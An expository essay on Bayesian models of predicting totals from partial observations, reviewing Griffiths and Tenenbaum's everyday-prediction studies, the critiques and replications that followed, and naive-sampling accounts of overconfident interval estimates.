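Suppose you are equally likely to hear about the film at any level of takings between zero and the final total. The likelihood is then 1/θ for any θ of at least m. Film takings roughly follow a power law, with many small earners and a few enormous ones, so a suitable prior has a density proportional to 1/θ^γ, where γ (gamma) is positive. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/θ^(γ+1) above m. This is the Pareto posterior with n = 1 and K = γ − 1, provided that m is above the prior's minimum, so its median is

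2^(1/γ) × m.

For a power-law prior with exponent γ, the best guess is always the same multiple of the amount seen. For the scale-invariant prior, γ is 1 and the multiple is 2, which is also the median under Gott's rule. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) found in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* that the power law that best fits real film takings has a γ of about 1.7, which gives a multiple of about 1.5. The predicted total is therefore about $60 million for a film that has taken $40 million so far, and about $9 million for one that has taken $6 million.

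A fixed multiple gives absurd answers for life spans. As Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out, multiplying by 1.5 would give a ten-year-old girl a life of 15 years and her 75-year-old grandfather a life of 112. Life spans approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The posterior is this curve divided by θ and cut off below the person's present age. Its median has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives 71 years for a man of 18, 72 at 39, 77 at 61, 91 at 83 and 101 at 96. The guess hardly changes with age among young men, and for very old men it is only a few years above their present age.

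The third kind of prior is the Erlang distribution, with a density proportional to θ·e^(−θ/β). It rises from zero to a peak and then falls away exponentially, and the parameter β (beta) sets its scale. Dividing by θ leaves e^(−θ/β), so the posterior probability that θ exceeds x is e^(−(x−m)/β) and the median is

m + β log 2.

The best guess is therefore m plus a fixed amount, however large m is. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that this prior suits the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives.

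### The survey of everyday predictions

Griffiths and Tenenbaum put such questions to two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142. Each student answered five questions about different phenomena, and each question gave one of five amounts, chosen at random. In one question, students imagined that a friend had read out her favourite line of poetry and said it was line 5 of a poem, and they predicted the poem's length. The instructions were to rely on intuition and avoid complicated calculations.

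| Phenomenon | Amounts given | Real distribution | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings ($ million) | 1, 6, 10, 40, 100 | Power law | 174 |
| Poem lengths (lines) | 2, 5, 12, 32, 67 | Power law | 197 |
| Life spans (years) | 18, 39, 61, 83, 96 | Gaussian | 197 |
| Pharaohs' reigns (years) | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 | Erlang | 191 |
| Film running times (minutes) | 30, 60, 80, 95, 110 | Gaussian | 136 |
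| Terms in the US House (years) | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 | Erlang | 130 |
| Cake baking times (minutes) | 10, 20, 35, 50, 70 | Irregular | 126 |
| Time on hold (minutes) | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 | Unknown | 158 |

The larger group made predictions about the first four phenomena, and the smaller group about the last four. Both groups also predicted how long a marriage would last, but 52 per cent answered "forever", so Griffiths and Tenenbaum left those answers out. The figure for time on hold must contain a mistake, because it is larger than the 142 people who supposedly answered the question.

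To find the best possible predictions, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real data, including the takings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems and the baking times in 619 cake recipes. They used these distributions as priors and compared the posterior medians with the students' median answers. For life spans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and House terms, they judged the two indistinguishable. The answers for cakes were also close, although baking times follow no simple curve.

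The agreement is more impressive because the model had no parameters to adjust for these comparisons. The results are also evidence against the idea that people use a single prior for everything. The 1/θ prior would double every amount, so the predicted lifespan would be 36 years for a man of 18 and 192 years for a man of 96.

Students overestimated the reigns of pharaohs. Real reigns fit an Erlang distribution with β = 9.34, so the best guess adds about 6.5 years to the time already served. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical reign lasted, and the median answer was 30 years. An Erlang distribution with that median has β = 17.9 and adds about 12.4 years, which closely matches the first group's predictions. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the distribution fitted to real reigns gives a total of 17.5 years, and the one based on the students' median answer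 gives 23.4. The students seem to have had roughly the right shape of distribution in mind but overestimated how long reigns lasted.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no real distribution of time on hold, so they inferred the prior from people's answers. A power law with γ = 2.43 fitted best, and it gives a predicted total wait of 1.33 times the time already spent waiting. This is an estimate of what people believe about queues and doesn't test whether their predictions are accurate.

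The study gives little evidence about whether people respect the floor, the rule that a total cannot be smaller than the part already seen, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum discarded answers below the amount given. They also discarded answers that were not numbers, and they do not say how many fell into each category. For film takings, they dropped 34 of the 208 answers, or 16 per cent. Some of the students whose answers were dropped may have given the amount still to come instead of the total.

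### More than one observation

In 2000, Griffiths and Tenenbaum presented *Teacakes, Trains, Taxicabs and Toxins*, a Bayesian account of predicting the future that includes the taxicab problem. In *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference* (2011), they report five experiments on how prior knowledge, multiple observations and the independence of those observations affect people's predictions. Some experiments described a situation to people, and others let them experience it directly.

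In theory, the best guess depends on whether the observations are independent. Under the 1/θ prior, it is 2m after one observation, 1.41m after two independent observations and 1.26m after three. Suppose you look at the same cake after 10, 20 and 35 minutes in the oven. If the moment of your last look was random and the earlier looks add no information about the total baking time, you still have only one useful observation, and the best guess is 70 minutes. Someone who applied the rule for three independent observations would guess 44 minutes and probably take the cake out too early.

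Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people combined prior knowledge with observations as their Bayesian model predicts, and that some simpler rules could not explain the answers. For example, a rule that always multiplies the largest value by the same number cannot adjust for the number of observations.

### Two remembered examples may be enough

A group's median guess can be accurate even when its members know very little. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) cite this example in asking whether Griffiths and Tenenbaum's results reflect the wisdom of individuals or of crowds. Each student in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study had answered only one question about films, so nobody could tell whether individual students knew how film takings are distributed.

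Mozer and colleagues simulated people who remember two examples of each phenomenon. A simulated person discards any example smaller than the amount given and answers with the smallest one left. If neither is large enough, the person adds 30 per cent to the amount given. Someone who remembers poems of 5 and 12 lines would predict a poem length of 5 lines when given line 2, 12 when given line 7 and 26 when given line 20.

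Mozer and colleagues simulated groups of the same size as the real ones and compared the simulated groups' median answers with the students'. They measured the error relative to how much the students' medians varied between the five amounts, so giving the students' average answer every time would produce an error of 1.

| Phenomenon | Error of Bayesian model | Error of two-example model |
|---|---|---|
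| Cake baking times | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Terms in the US House | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Film takings | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Film running times | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Poem lengths | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Time on hold | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Life spans | 0.26 | 1.25 |

The two-example model fitted better for six of the eight phenomena, though often only slightly. It failed on life spans because it predicted that most men of 96 would live to 124.8. Reducing the added 30 per cent to 3 per cent cut the error to 0.19, but a person needs to know something about how long people can live to choose the smaller figure. The errors of 1 or more for running times weaken one of Griffiths and Tenenbaum's five close matches, though the students' medians for running times varied so little that even small misses raise the error a lot.

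Taking the smaller example helps because it partly reproduces the effect of the 1/θ likelihood, which favours smaller totals. Suppose a person remembers two films that both earned more than m. Under the power law for film takings, the smaller total has a median of 1.63m, close to the Bayesian answer of 1.5m. If the person remembered only one such film and repeated its total, the median answer would be 2.65m. The resemblance disappears when a person remembers many such films, because the smallest total is then almost equal to m.

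The two-example model's results also varied no more between repeated experiments than Griffiths and Tenenbaum had estimated for theirs. The survey's results therefore fit both a group of well-informed people and a group of people who each know almost nothing.

### Asking the same person again and again

To separate the two explanations, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, used iterated learning, in which a person's answer to one question determines the next. They recruited 35 people at universities in Australia and Louisiana. Each person answered 20 questions about each of eight phenomena, in a random order. If the first question about life spans gave an age of 83 and the person predicted a life of 90 years, the next question gave an age drawn at random between 0 and 90, and so on.

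If a person reasons by Bayes' rule and answers by drawing a total at random from the posterior, their answers eventually follow their prior. When a total is drawn from the prior and a partial amount is then drawn uniformly between zero and that total, the posterior gives the probability that each possible total produced that partial amount. A new total drawn from the posterior therefore has the same distribution as the first. So once the answers follow the prior, they continue to do so, and under fairly general conditions they approach it from any starting point.

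Someone who remembers only two examples, such as lives of 70 and 89 years, behaves very differently. Given an age of 83, this person answers 89. The next age is then chosen at random between 0 and 89, so it has a 79 per cent chance of being below 70. Once an age falls below 70, the person answers 70, every later age is 70 or less, and the answer never changes.

People's answers did not settle on one number. Lewandowsky and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's last ten answers about each phenomenon. The two-example model predicts a slope of zero in almost every case, but the average slope was 0.86 for film takings, 0.82 for pharaohs' reigns and 0.65 for poem lengths. Only one of the 35 people had a slope of zero or less for film takings. The average slopes were smaller for life spans (0.22) and running times (0.13), as expected from the Gaussian prior.

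The distribution of the last ten answers was closer to the Bayesian model's prediction than to the two-example model's for four of the six phenomena with usable real data. The two-example model did slightly better for poems and life spans. The individual lines also differed from the ideal ones in places. With the power law for film takings, the best guess has a slope of 1.5 and starts from zero, but the average line had a slope of 0.86 and started at $44 million. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people rely on two fixed memories, but weaker evidence that each person makes the best possible prediction.

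Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that another small-sample account could explain their results. A person might have many examples in memory and recall a different few for each question, giving less weight to larger totals. With enough stored examples, the answers would look the same as those of the Bayesian model. Four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) support the idea that people estimate from small samples drawn from memory. Participants sometimes guessed values that they correctly identified as the least likely when asked directly. This would be hard to explain if they had consulted an accurate picture of the whole distribution rather than a few recalled cases.

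### Are the predictions really optimal?

In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) criticised both the way Griffiths and Tenenbaum displayed their results and the assumptions behind them. The graphs show predicted totals, which include the amount the student already knew. A student told about line 67 needs no knowledge of poetry to say that the poem has at least 67 lines. This minimum makes any sensible model look accurate, so a better test is to compare the model's and the students' predictions of how many lines remain.

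Marcus and Davis also questioned the assumption of uniform sampling. People's favourite lines are often the first or last in a poem, and last lines are favourites about twice as often as first ones. In their supplement, they used an online collection of favourite passages to calculate new predictions. Of the 50 passages centred beyond line 12, 31 were centred within two lines of the end of the poem.

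| Predicted lines still to come | Line 2 | Line 5 | Line 12 | Line 32 | Line 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Model with uniform sampling | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Model with real favourite passages | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The uniform model looks less accurate here than it does for totals. At line 12, students predicted twice as many further lines as the model did. But the model based on real favourite passages, which should be the better guide to poems, fits the students' predictions much worse. The students seem to have known something about the lengths of poems but ignored where favourite lines occur. If so, their predictions would be reasonable for a random line but poor for the question they were asked.

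Film takings raise a similar problem because films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days and $533 million in total, so hardly anyone would have heard that it had taken $10 million. A film picked at random from those now showing has probably earned most of its final total. Suppose the probability density of the fraction earned so far is proportional to that fraction, so that you are twice as likely to hear of a film near 80 per cent of its total as near 40 per cent. The likelihood is then proportional to 1/θ² instead of 1/θ, and the best prediction falls from 1.5 to about 1.29 times the takings so far. A film that has taken $40 million should end at about $52 million, and the students' answers, which were close to the uniform model's, would be too high.

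Griffiths and Tenenbaum, with four other researchers, replied to the criticism in *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015). According to Marcus and Davis's response, *Still searching for principles*, Goodman and colleagues argued that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis". On this view, a prediction can be optimal under stated assumptions without being the best in every respect. Goodman and colleagues also defended a separate theory of communication, showing that its rule for turning probabilities into choices had been consistent from paper to paper. Marcus and Davis conceded that point but replied that other Bayesian models use other rules, with no general principle for choosing between them. For example, the 2006 study uses the posterior median, while other studies assume people pick the most probable answer or choose each answer in proportion to its probability.

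The criticism weakens the claim that people's predictions are optimal in the strongest sense, because the best prediction depends on how the partial amount came to light. It is less of a problem for the finding that people treat life spans, films and reigns differently. *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015), a blog post, discusses a proposal by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers to keep Bayesian models as descriptions of how people think without claiming that they think optimally. The pharaohs are a good example, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum could explain students' answers with a prior that was wrong about Egypt but matched what the students believed.

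### Forecasting an unfamiliar epidemic

People cannot easily use a distribution of past totals for something they have hardly ever experienced. For *Prediction From Minimal Experience* (2023), Lu, Lu and colleagues asked people in China in February and March 2020 how many days it would take for the country's daily new COVID-19 cases to fall to zero. They analysed 5,539 forecasts from 418 people, who answered once a day for up to 14 days.

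Lu and colleagues compared four explanations of how people make predictions about an epidemic. The first was the taxicab approach, which combines the time since the epidemic began with a prior for how long epidemics last. The second was that people simulate the spread of the disease, and the third was that they fit a bell-shaped curve to the case numbers. The fourth, which fitted best, was that people project the recent pattern of case numbers forward, giving more weight to the latest days.

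People following the epidemic had much more information than its age, so this result doesn't contradict the survey of everyday predictions. A steep fall in new cases suggests that the end is near, whereas a power-law prior for the duration makes the expected remaining time longer every day. Two control experiments with a story unrelated to disease gave similar results. In those experiments, people with a lot of experience also made different predictions from people with little, even after seeing the same data. The forecasters in the main study were volunteers with an average age of 24, and four-fifths were women, so the results may not hold for the whole population. But the study suggests that the taxicab model describes people's predictions best when they know similar cases and the amount so far is all they know about the current one.

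### Ranges that are too narrow

People asked for a range instead of a single guess have to judge how far the truth might lie beyond the cases that come to mind, and they do this badly. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reports that when people give ranges they are 100 per cent sure contain the answer, often only about 40 per cent of those ranges do.

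Hansson and colleagues attribute this to "naive sampling". To estimate the population of Burma, a person recalls a few other Asian countries and assumes that the spread of their populations matches the spread for all Asian countries. The person then uses the smallest and largest recalled populations as the ends of the "100 per cent" range. In a simulation with 188 countries, ranges based on three recalled countries contained the true population only half the time.

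The symmetry argument gives the same figure. If n recalled values and the unknown one are exchangeable, the unknown value is the smallest or the largest of the n + 1 with probability 2/(n+1). It therefore lies inside the range of the recalled values with probability

(n−1) / (n+1)

which is one third for two cases, one half for three and three quarters for seven. The 40 per cent that Hansson and colleagues report is about what one would expect from people who recall two or three cases and go no further.

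A sensible range for the next value has to be much wider than the range of the cases a person recalls. If three cases come from a uniform distribution with both ends unknown, and the prior for its width is scale-invariant, the central 95 per cent range for the next value is about 5.3 times as wide as the range of the three cases. Few people would widen their range that much.

Naive sampling also predicts that people should be fairly accurate when someone else supplies a range and they only have to judge its probability. This is because the share of a small sample that falls inside a given range is a nearly unbiased estimate of the population's share, whereas a small sample's own range is nearly always narrower than the population's. Hansson and colleagues tested this on 40 students. Twenty produced ranges for countries' populations at confidence levels of 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and the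 other twenty judged the probability that those same ranges were correct. As predicted, the students who produced the ranges were much more overconfident. Juslin, Winman and Hansson set out the theory more fully in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), arguing that people describe their samples accurately but mistake a sample's properties for the population's.

Another possible explanation is that participants may prefer a narrow range because it sounds more informative, even if it is often wrong. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, one contributor points out that most such studies give people no incentive to state honest ranges. This preference could also explain why people who only have to judge the same range give it a realistic probability. Rewarding accurate ranges and varying how many cases people have seen would help to separate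 the two explanations.

Tenenbaum's subjects, by contrast, drew their rectangles well beyond the outermost dots. Seeing all the examples on a screen and being asked to find the edges of the range may have reminded them that the edges lay further out. Someone estimating the population of Burma has to recall example countries first and may never consider the ones they didn't recall.

*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog post, suggests widening an intuitive range by a fixed factor. Its example starts with a guess that the American football player Tom Brady threw for 20,000 to 100,000 yards in his career. Multiplying the width of that range on a logarithmic scale by 1.5 gives about 13,000 to 150,000. The example does not test the method, because the true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first range.

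A fixed factor also doesn't adjust for how many cases a person has in mind. Under the same uniform model, the full range of three cases already has a 50 per cent chance of containing the next value, but the range of two cases has to be made 1.67 times as wide to reach 50 per cent.
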